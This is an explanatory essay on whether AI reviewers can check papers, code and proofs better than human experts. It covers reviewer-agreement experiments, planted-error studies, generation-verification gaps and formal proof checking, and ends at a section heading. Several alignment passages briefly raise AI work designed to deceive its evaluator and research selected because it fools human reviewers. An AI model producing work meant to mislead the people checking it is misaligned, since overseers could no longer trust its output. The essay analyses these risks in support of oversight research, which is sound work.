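# Can AI check work better than human experts, and what would it mean to let it?

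## What does it mean to be better than an expert at checking?

Checking means examining finished work to find out whether it is right. Scientific journals send manuscripts to other researchers in the field for peer review. Software teams have a colleague read each change to a program before adding it to the product, mathematicians referee one another's proofs, and in many breast-screening programmes two radiologists read every image. A checker, human or machine, accepts the work, rejects it, or reports errors in it.

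Until recently, almost all checkers of this kind were human experts. Now large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text, can also read a paper or a piece of code and write criticisms of it. A checker built on such a model is called an AI reviewer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, ran one on all 22,977 main-track submissions.

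If AI reviewers keep improving, someone will propose a handover, after which people would act on the AI's verdict without repeating the check. The case for it would rest on the claim that the AI is consistently better than the experts. Anyone testing that claim first has to decide what counts as an error, how many false accusations to accept for each error caught, and which experts to compare the AI with. They also need to know how good those experts are.

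### Verification and validation

Engineers divide checking into verification, which establishes whether a product meets its specification, and validation, which establishes whether it is the right product for its purpose. In NASA's guidance for systems engineers, verification means proof that the product complies with each "shall" statement in the requirements, while validation means showing that it does its job in the environment where people will use it, to the satisfaction of the customer and other stakeholders. Both can use the same methods (test, analysis, inspection or demonstration), but verification compares the product with the approved requirements, while validation compares it with the concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized the distinction in two questions, which appear in GlobalSpec's *Requirements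 Engineering for Software and Systems*. Verification asks "am I building the product right?" and validation asks "am I building the right product?"

A payroll program that correctly applies the tax rate in its specification will pass verification, but if that rate is last year's, every employee will get the wrong pay. Only someone who asks what the program is for will notice the error.

Checking a research paper also involves both verification and validation, though papers have no specification. Referees verify a paper when they rework the statistics or follow a proof line by line. They validate it when they ask whether a trial measured anything patients care about, or whether a result is new enough to publish. Review forms commonly combine all of this in a single overall score. The distinction matters for comparing machines with people, because verification usually has an answer that doesn't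 depend on who is asking, while validation often doesn't. Finding more broken proofs than any referee would be good evidence that a machine can verify papers, but weak evidence that it should choose which ones deserve a reader's time.

### Measuring a checker

To score a checker, a tester needs ground truth, which is the best available fact about whether the work is right, established independently of the checker being tested. Sometimes the tester knows the answer because she planted the error herself. Sometimes later events settle it, as when a biopsy confirms a tumour or a program crashes. If the tester uses the experts' verdict as ground truth, every disagreement counts against the machine, so it can at best tie with the experts, even if it is better than they are.

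Suppose a checker goes through 1,000 items, of which 100 are wrong. It rejects 70 of the wrong items and accepts the other 30, and it rejects 45 of the 900 correct ones. Its recall, the share of real errors that it finds, is 70%. Its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong items that it accepts, is 30%. Its false alarm rate, the share of correct items that it rejects, is 5%. Its precision, the share of rejected items that are wrong, is 70 out of 115, or 61%. (For a checker that lists individual errors, precision is the share of its reported errors that are real.) It accepts 885 items, of which 30, or 3.4%, are wrong.

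Now let only 10 of the 1,000 items be wrong, and leave the checker exactly as it was.

| | 100 of 1,000 wrong | 10 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong items caught | 70 | 7 |
| Wrong items passed | 30 | 3 |
| Good items rejected | 45 | 49.5 |
| Recall | 70% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 61% | 12% |
| Share of accepted items still wrong | 3.4% | 0.3% |

(The half item is an average over many batches.) Precision collapses because good items, which are the source of false alarms, now outnumber bad ones by much more. Anyone who follows up the rejections has to go through about eight to find one real error, up from fewer than two. The accepted pile also looks ten times cleaner, but only because the work had fewer errors when it came in.

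In general, with $p$ for the share of items that are wrong, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false alarm rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

$$\text{share of accepted items still wrong} = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Test sets often contain many more errors than ordinary work does. If half the items in a test are wrong, the same checker has a precision of 93%, but its precision would be much lower in daily use, where errors are rarer. Recall and the false alarm rate change less between tests and daily use, if the errors are similar in kind and difficulty.

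Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a checker when errors are rare. The checker in the example gets 92.5% of its verdicts right in the first batch and 94.8% in the second. A checker that approves everything without reading it would get 90% and 99% right in the same batches.

Which of two checkers is better can also depend on the base rate, the share of items that are wrong. An expert might catch 60 of the 100 wrong items and reject only 9 of the 900 good ones. The machine above catches ten more errors than this expert but raises 36 more false alarms, so it is better if a missed error does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 10 of the 1,000 items are wrong and both checkers perform at the same rates, the machine catches one more error and raises about 40 more false alarms. A missed error would then have to do more than about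 40 times as much harm as a false alarm for the machine to be better. A claim that one checker is "better" therefore means little without the base rate and some idea of how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### What "consistently" could mean

The easiest claim to support is that a machine is better on average. Suppose 100 items are wrong, 80 because of calculation slips and 20 because of a faulty design. The machine finds 69 of the slips and one of the faulty designs, while the expert finds 45 slips and 15 faulty designs. The machine finds more errors overall, 70 to 60, but an editor who replaced the expert with it would catch 5% of the faulty designs instead of 75%. The claim that a machine is better on every class of error is much stronger, and a tester has to test each class separately to support it.

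Where a single error can kill a patient, people will care more about the worst cases than about the average or the classes. Sample size then becomes an obstacle. A checker that misses none of 20 faulty designs in a test could still, at 95% confidence, be missing up to 14% of such designs in general. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 faulty designs of the same class without a single miss, and for errors that are both rare and serious, 300 examples may not be available.

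A checker that outperforms experts now may not do so later. The work changes, authors learn what the checker tends to overlook, and a supplier can replace the model behind an AI reviewer overnight. A good result in March is evidence about the March version on the kind of work it checked that month. Showing that a machine is consistently better over time therefore requires repeated testing.

### How far experts agree with one another

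Human experts may not meet these standards either. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice tested whether its reviewers agree. In 2014 the programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. They revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that completed both reviews, the committees both accepted 22, both rejected 101, and disagreed on 43 (26%). Each committee accepted only 43 or 44 papers, so each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

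The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that 203 of 882 duplicated papers (23.0%) got opposite recommendations. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with about 77% by chance. The 23.0% slightly understates the disagreement, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues included these because authors are more likely to withdraw after bad reviews, but without them the disagreement is 27%.

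The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one picked 29 papers for talks and other highlighted slots, the other picked 25, and three papers were on both lists.

How much of this is error? Cortes and Lawrence fitted a simple model to the 2014 scores. The score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ is

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

where $f_i$ is the quality on which all reviewers of the paper agree, $b_j$ is the reviewer's general tendency to score high or low, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is this reviewer's own opinion of this paper. The fitted variances were 1.28 for the shared quality, 0.24 for the tendency and 1.27 for the private opinion. Once the tendency is out of the way, then, half of the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers do not share. The model predicts a correlation of about 0.50 between the scores of two committees, and the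 observed one was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065.

Much of that private opinion probably concerns validation, meaning whether the work is new, whether it is interesting, and whether its contribution outweighs its limitations. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews for papers on which the two committees had disagreed. The chairs judged the paper borderline in 48% of their answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in 7%. They answered for only 99 of the 203 papers, and those who replied may have been the more diligent ones.

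Some of the split verdicts, though, were failures of checking, in which one committee missed an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or closely related earlier work that the other had found. Four papers that one committee accepted, one of them for a highlighted slot, were ultimately rejected for flaws that the organisers considered fatal. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

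More agreement would not by itself make the verdicts right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees which both judged papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. They had no ground truth, so they used citations as a rough substitute. Among accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between review scores and later citations (0.05). They did find a significant correlation among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, and concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

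This makes human accept-or-reject decisions an awkward target for AI reviewers. A machine that matched all of one committee's decisions would still disagree with another committee on about half of the accepted papers. Kim and colleagues add that two reviews can make the same recommendation but list entirely different problems, so they had scientists judge each criticism instead.

### How many errors experts find

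When nobody has a complete list of a paper's errors, researchers can still test reviewers by planting known ones. In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses, sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers and received 221 reports. On average, a reviewer commented on two of the eight. The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made any difference to the number of errors found, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1.

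Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment in a column for Times Higher Education, *The peer review drugs don't work*. Nobody found more than five of the eight errors and a fifth of the reviewers found none. (He puts the number of reviewers at 300, which matches neither figure in the published abstract, so his details deserve a little caution.)

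Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) published a larger study, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and sent all of them the same three test papers over the study period. The papers described trials of ways of organising clinical work, and each contained nine major and five minor errors in method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors before any training, then 2.71 on the second paper and 3.0 on the third. Recall for major errors was therefore 29% to 33%, and training changed it only slightly.

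Reviewers caught biased randomisation, the unfair assignment of patients to treatments, more often than any other error. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. The reviewers who would have let the paper through had, on the whole, noticed less of what was wrong with it, which is worrying for anyone relying on a single favourable report.

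These numbers may understate what the reviewers could see. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the unwitting subjects of the eight-error experiment. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she wrote that she had listed three fatal flaws, declared the paper unpublishable, and offered to list the rest if the editors asked, but they never did. A count of reported errors would score her at three out of eight, although she had reached the right verdict and had no reason to go on. This objection applies to reviewers who rejected the paper, but not to those who found no errors or recommended publication.

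Experts can also reverse themselves over time. *Peer review* (Smith, 2006) describes an experiment in which Peters and Ceci took 12 articles that psychology journals had already published, changed the authors' names and institutions, and resubmitted them to the same journals. Three journals noticed. Of the other nine articles, the journals rejected eight for poor quality. Peters and Ceci attributed this to bias against obscure institutions, and they may well have been right. But Smith's account mentions no comparison group of articles that kept the original names, so it is hard to tell bias from the ordinary noise that the NeurIPS experiments measured.

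In software, Michael Fagan described a formal inspection procedure at IBM in 1976, with separate stages for planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. Modern code review is lighter, usually one colleague reading a change on a screen. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) summarises the later evidence. Bacchelli and Bird, studying review at Microsoft, found that developers want it to catch defects but that the comments are mostly about style, small improvements and what the author intended. Czerwonka and colleagues, also writing about Microsoft, concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs" and that their value lies mainly in spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. Monperrus takes "bugs" here to mean deep errors of logic. He wants to abolish mandatory human review, so his selection of evidence may favour that view. A study of review comments also cannot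 give a recall figure, because nobody knows how many bugs the reviewers missed.

### When errors are rare

The second column of the table assumed that a checker still catches 70% of errors when errors become ten times rarer, which is doubtful for people. Psychologists who study visual search, in which people look for a target in a cluttered picture, find that observers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They call this the prevalence effect. One common explanation is that people who keep finding nothing spend less time on each picture and become more willing to answer that nothing is there. If recall fell from 70% to 50% in the batch with 10 wrong items, the checker would pass five of them instead of three.

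It is less clear how far this applies to manuscripts and code, because a referee does not look at hundreds of near-identical items in a row. The planted-error studies cannot settle the question, since their papers contained eight or fourteen errors each, presumably far more than a typical submission. A single mistake in an otherwise sound paper could be harder to find than these studies suggest. But a reviewer may also stop early when a paper is full of errors, as Greenhalgh did, which lowers the measured recall. The studies don't show which effect is larger.

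### Which expert?

The typical medical reviewer finds about 30% of the major errors in a paper, and a machine that beats the typical reviewer does not necessarily beat a good one. In the study by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article about predatory publishing, repeats the study's standard deviation of 1.9 errors. A reviewer one standard deviation above the mean therefore found about four and a half errors, or half. Some of that spread is luck, so picking out the top scorers afterwards would overstate their ability. Even so, the gap is wide enough that whether a machine beats human reviewers can depend on which reviewers it is compared with. Kim and colleagues compared three AI reviewers (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) with the human referees of 82 papers in *Nature*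 and its sister journals. All three beat the lowest-rated referee on every measure, but only GPT-5.2 clearly beat the top-rated one on the overall score.

Journals and conferences rarely rely on one reviewer, so a panel is often the fairer comparison. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of finding any given error, together they would find $1 - 0.7^3$, or 66%, of the errors. The true figure must be lower, because everyone finds the easy errors and all three miss some others. But reviewers do seem to notice different things. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that the first had raised. A machine that found 50% of errors would find many more than the typical BMJ reviewer, but might still find fewer than three such reviewers would together.

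A fair comparison also has to hold time equal. NeurIPS does not pay its reviewers, and medical referees often work unpaid too, in hours they take from other work. The planted-error studies measured the checking that journals actually get, which may be a good deal less than an expert could do with a free week and a reason to look for every mistake. That is the right comparison for an editor deciding whether to use a machine, preferably with the whole panel's checking included. But it can't show that the machine can find errors that experts cannot unless the experts are given enough time to look.

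## When is checking easier than doing the work?

A referee spends hours on a paper that took its authors months, which suggests that checking is much easier than doing the work. If that were true in general, machines could check work they couldn't do themselves, and people could check work that only a machine could produce.

For some tasks, such as factoring a number into primes, checking an answer is certainly easier than finding it. Someone who looks for the two prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order has to go through 22 that fail before reaching 83. Once she has the answer, 83 and 97, anyone can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference becomes enormous as the numbers grow. John D. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, but finding them from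 the product is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that.

Computer scientists put problems like this in a class called NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For factoring, the question could be "does this number have a factor below 100?", and the evidence is the factor. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve from scratch in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

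*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning by treating a deduction as a path from premises to a conclusion. With ten possible inferences at each step, there are 100 million eight-step arguments. Someone looking for a valid one may have to try many of them, while someone checking a given argument has only eight steps to examine.

### Why this doesn't carry over to essays and experiments

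NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. If P and NP are different, some of these problems are hard to solve, but we can't draw conclusions from that about work that is hard to check.

Checking is sometimes harder than doing the work. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Similarly, anyone can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm that a large number has this property without more information. If the person who made the number also provides the primes, confirming it is easy. The difficulty of a check therefore depends partly on what evidence the author supplies.

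The theory is also about worst cases. It would show that any method of solving certain problems must be slow on some inputs as they get longer, but we can infer little from that about how hard a particular problem is. Most importantly, the theory requires an exact test of what counts as a right answer. Nobody can write down such a test for a good essay, a sensible research plan or an experiment worth running, so a computer can't apply one, however fast it is.

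### The verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

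Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts. He says this works best if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. People can sometimes create these conditions in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does much the same for a program.

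Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But he notes that benchmarks rarely become popular unless they are easy to check, so this record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The law seems reasonable as a rule of thumb, though his word "proportional" is more exact than the evidence supports.

Checking is also a task, so the law should apply to training checkers. To train an AI reviewer, developers need examples of work whose correct verdict they already know. These are easiest to get where an answer key or a set of tests exists, which is also where people least need an AI reviewer. The reviewer's usefulness on other work depends on whether its skill transfers.

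### Evaluation as a ground for optimism

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike relied on the claim that "evaluation is easier than generation". He was then working at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If the claim is right, AI systems could do much of the alignment research while people concentrate on judging the results. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has made a similar claim.

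Leike's examples include sports, smartphones and jobs. Spectators can see who is winning a game that they couldn't play, and a company can tell whether an employee is useful without doing the employee's job. He also cites the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet the committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions and on 94% of decisions about highlighted papers.

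Much of this agreement would be expected by chance. Chance would have produced about 65% agreement on acceptance. The 94% seems to consist mostly of papers that neither committee highlighted. Two committees picking equally few papers at random would also have matched on about 94%. The experiment shows that reviewing is much quicker than writing, but it is weak evidence that quick reviews are correct.

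Leike himself lists exceptions to the idea that checking is easier than doing the work. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers can't judge nutritional supplements without a laboratory, and the market is full of poor ones. He also warns that work designed to deceive the evaluator may be much harder to judge. If a reviewer can't safely run a piece of suspicious code, he notes, rewriting it could be easier than finding what is hidden in it.

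### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), thinks that such exceptions are the norm. He writes that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed that would have been worth paying to fix. One of his examples is a desk and screen that hold the neck at a slightly awkward angle. The buyer doesn't notice the angle, and when her neck hurts later she doesn't know why. Buyers can't avoid flaws they don't see, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. Wentworth expects the same to happen when people delegate research to AI without knowing what to look for.

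In the discussion below the post, he argues that most real problems are not in NP. He can't write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him, because he doesn't know his own long-term values well enough. He also can't tell from a single biology paper whether its result is basically correct, though he could spot clumsily invented data. If 100 people each build one part of a product and it fails, a worker may never learn whether her part caused the failure.

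Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this attacks the claim that verification is easy, when the actual claim is that it is easier than generation. A refrigerator with hidden flaws is a counterexample only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Mark Xu similarly noted that he can tell that a water bottle doesn't leak, but he can't make one. He also accused Wentworth of moving from the claim that some properties are hard to verify to the much stronger claim that most important ones are. Wentworth answered that a single hard-to-verify property is enough if people's survival depends on it.

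I think each side is right about a different decision. Shah's comparison is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to do a job or delegate it.

Even if checking is easier than doing the work, someone deciding whether to act on a verdict still needs to know how often such verdicts are wrong.

Other commenters asked what happens when a checker is unsure. She can reject work she doesn't understand or ask for a simpler version, so the dangerous cases are the ones where she is confident and wrong. Choosing the work that looks best to her can make these cases more common. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) objected that selecting research this way also favours research that fools the human reviewer. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

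### The generation-verification gap

Researchers have tested the claim on language models by asking whether a model's verdicts can improve a set of answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the standard definition. A generator $f$ produces an answer $y$ to a question $x$, and $u(x,y)$ is the answer's true score, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The generator's average score is

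$$J(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}[u(x,y)]$$

A checker $g$, which may be the same model, gives each answer its own score $\hat{u}_g(x,y)$. A weighting rule $w$ turns that score into a decision, such as keeping an answer if it scores at least 8 out of 10. Reweighting the generator's answers in this way gives a new distribution, $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$, and the generation-verification gap is the improvement:

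$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

Suppose a model gets a question right in 40 of 100 attempts, and the checker accepts 32 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Of the 44 accepted answers, 73% are right, up from 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 33 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. Here the largest possible improvement is 60 points, from 40% to 100%, so the relative gap is 33/60, or 55%.

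With a simple accept-or-reject rule, the gap on a question is positive whenever the checker accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. A positive gap shows that the verdicts carry some information, but the checker can still accept far too much wrong work.

Even when checking is easier than solving in theory, a model may not be able to check reliably. Song and colleagues tested models on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, where checking means looking for repeated numbers in rows, columns and boxes. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and using its own verdicts to filter its answers added 17 percentage points. For the three smaller Qwen-2 models, the gain was about zero, apparently because they couldn't reliably do even this simple check.

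On trivia questions, none of the Qwen-2 models had a gap of even one point. Song and colleagues suggested that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking adds nothing. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, complicate this. They trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with more training. They found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, depending on how widely the web covers a subject. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort was right 50% of the time. Given a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. (A coin toss would get half of these yes-or-no questions right but would almost never produce a correct score, so the raw percentages exaggerate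 the difference.)

The two results may be compatible. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues gave models wrong answers that the models had not written. A model presumably already rates its own wrong answers as plausible. Davidson and colleagues also found that after they retrained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct, which is a problem when models check recent work.

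Who produced the work also matters in reasoning tasks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models from families such as Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 on nine sets of problems. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers by models of a different family. Stronger solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, including their own. Gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in other subjects. Song and colleagues had found that the gap also shrinks as the generator becomes stronger, because its mistakes are harder to detect. A checker that works well on today's AI-written code may therefore do worse as the models writing the code improve.

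Training a model to solve problems doesn't reliably make it a better checker. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions, then had them judge another model's solutions. Solver training left the smallest model's accuracy at judging at 46%, while checker training raised it to 62%. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of training worked almost equally well (69% and 70%). Checker training also made the models about as good at solving problems as solver training did. But all of this relied on reference answers to determine which verdicts were right.

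### What could settle a disagreement?

Whether developers can train a better checker, and whether anyone could tell that they had succeeded, depends largely on what could show who is right when an AI and an expert disagree about a piece of work.

A mechanical check can completely settle some disagreements, such as whether a number's factors are right, a sudoku has been solved correctly, or a proof written in a formal language is valid. A program applies the same check to the ten-thousandth item as to the first, and it takes little enough compute to run on everything instead of a sample. Developers can also generate as much ground truth as they like. A language model is useful mainly for preparing the material, such as by extracting sample sizes and test statistics from a paper so that a program can recompute the p-values. The model can make extraction errors that the mechanical check won't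 necessarily reveal.

One can often check a program or data analysis by running it. A tired programmer may stop after a few dozen tests, but an AI can write and run thousands overnight, including tests of unlikely inputs. A failed test is good evidence of a mistake if the expected result was right, but a passed test covers only the inputs tried. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years.

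An expert's judgement may be the only evidence available today of a paper's novelty or a research plan's quality. An AI reviewer can read every appendix, follow up every reference and apply the same questions to every manuscript. But if developers train it on experts' verdicts, it learns to predict those verdicts, including their mistakes. It may average out some of the noise between individual reviewers, but it can't learn about errors that they all make. Developers can plant errors in a paper to get answers that don't depend on reviewers' judgement, but this works only for some flaws and can't show whether an idea is worth pursuing.

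Some work has an outcome that isn't known for years, such as a new diet, a long-term forecast or a drug meant to prolong life. An AI's tirelessness and low cost don't make the outcome come sooner. It can study thousands of old cases with known results, more than any expert will see in a career, but those cases may differ from the new ones. The record is also incomplete, because people usually learn what happened only to the work they accepted, not whether a drug they rejected would have worked. A checker trained on that record therefore gets little correction when it flags good work as bad.

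Checking a single clinical paper can involve both easy and hard tasks. A program can recompute the averages and someone can rerun the code, but judging the study's design takes an expert, and it may take a decade to learn whether the treatment helps patients. An AI could be far better than human referees at the first two tasks without anyone knowing how it compares on the other two.

### Why it is harder to show that nothing is missing

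It is easier to show that a proof is wrong than that it has no mistakes, because showing an error only takes pointing to the faulty line, while ruling out errors means examining every line. Complexity theory has a similar asymmetry. For problems in NP, a "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check, but a "no" answer may not. For example, one solution proves that a puzzle can be solved, but proving that it can't may require ruling out every possible attempt.

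This makes an AI's criticisms much easier to oversee than its approvals. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people would struggle to evaluate an entire code base written by a language model. But if another model points out a possible bug, they can check whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it. Debate uses the same principle, with one AI system pointing out flaws in another's argument to a human judge.

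Confirming reported bugs measures the checker's precision but not its recall. Programmers could fix every bug that an AI reports and rerun the AI until it reports none. The code might then be free of bugs or contain only bugs that this AI can't find, and the AI's output would be the same in both cases.

Omissions are harder still to catch, because there is no faulty sentence to find. A trial report may leave out the patients who dropped out while every sentence in it is true. A checker needs some idea of what the report should contain to notice the gap. Checklists help by replacing "is anything missing?" with specific questions, but only for omissions that somebody anticipated.

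Comparing the errors found by two checkers gives an estimate of how many remain. Biologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose one checker finds 20 errors, a second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second checker found half of the first one's errors. If it found half of all the errors, there are about 30 in total. Together the checkers have found 25, so about five are left. The method assumes that the checkers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. The estimate will be too low if both tend to miss the same difficult errors, as two AI reviewers built on related models may well do.

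## What does a formal proof checker settle?

When an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, a program can check every step and reject the proof if it has a gap. An ordinary paper leaves out most of the small steps, so referees have to fill them in or trust the author.

### How the check works

Many mathematicians use a formal language called Lean. The author first states the theorem in it. Someone then finds a proof, whether by hand, with a search program or by asking a language model. Lean expands the proof into a record of every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows one of a fixed list of rules.

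Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It means that for any propositions p and q, if `h` is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" is also true. The proof comes after `:=`. A proof of "q and p" needs a proof of q followed by a proof of p, so the author gives the second half of `h`, which proves q, and then the first half, which proves p. The kernel works out what each piece proves and compares it with what the statement requires. If the author had written `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, the first piece would prove p where the statement requires q, and Lean would reject the proof. Longer proofs need many more comparisons and more rules, but the kernel checks them in the same way.

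Whoever writes a proof therefore doesn't have to be honest, competent or human. An AI could guess a million times and submit the one attempt that passes, and that proof would be as valid as a professor's. A mistake in the program that searches for proofs wastes time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel is also faulty. Logicians call the part that everything depends on the trusted base, and they try to keep it small. The kernel of HOL Light, an older system, has fewer than 500 lines of code, so an expert can read all of it.

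The author has to fill in every gap, because a proof checker's kernel rejects any argument that leaves something out, even if every mathematician in the field would accept it.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof he had completed with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 300 pages and a large amount of computer calculation. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a team of twelve referees, who worked on it for several years. Their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain it was right, but that they couldn't certify all of it and had no energy left. The journal published the proof in 2005 anyway.

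By then, Hales had started the Flyspeck project to write a formal proof, mostly in HOL Light. The project finished in August 2014, and Hales and 21 co-authors published an account of it in 2017. The theorem that they proved is short. For every packing $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $r \geq 1$,

$$|V \cap B(0,r)| \leq \frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c r^2$$

$V$ is the set of centres of balls with radius 1, with no two centres closer than 2, and the left side counts the centres within distance $r$ of the origin. Multiplying this count by the volume of one ball, $4\pi/3$, and dividing by the volume of the region of radius $r$, $4\pi r^3/3$, gives a density of at most $\pi/\sqrt{18} + c/r$. As $r$ grows, $c/r$ approaches zero and the bound approaches $\pi/\sqrt{18}$, or about 74.05%, which is the density of the grocer's pyramid.

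Someone who wants to know whether Flyspeck proved Kepler's conjecture has to read this statement and the definitions behind it, and to trust or rerun the software. She doesn't have to read the 300 pages that the referees read. Flyspeck certified the theorem, but it didn't show that those pages were right. Hales had reorganised the argument for the formal proof, and in 2010 he and several colleagues had published a list of errors in the original, with corrections.

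### Does the statement say what its author meant?

Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. People still have to validate the statement's meaning by reading it.

Definitions can mislead a reader who assumes they match ordinary usage. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so "2 − 3 = 0" is a theorem, and dividing by zero gives zero. These conventions keep every operation defined, but an author who forgets them can prove something other than what she intended. Assumptions can also contradict one another. The kernel will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 17, because there are no such primes.

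Formal statements often differ from the ordinary-language problems they are meant to express. In 2025, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh found such differences in more than half of the problems in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems, though some were simplifications rather than mistakes. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of problem 124 on a well-known list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was valid, but the Lean version allowed sums to include the number 1, which an earlier paper by Erdős and colleagues had excluded. Allowing 1 made the problem much easier.

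AI provers probably make this problem worse. If someone runs a prover on hundreds of open questions, the ones it solves will include a disproportionate number whose formal statements are accidentally too easy.

### Added axioms and faulty kernels

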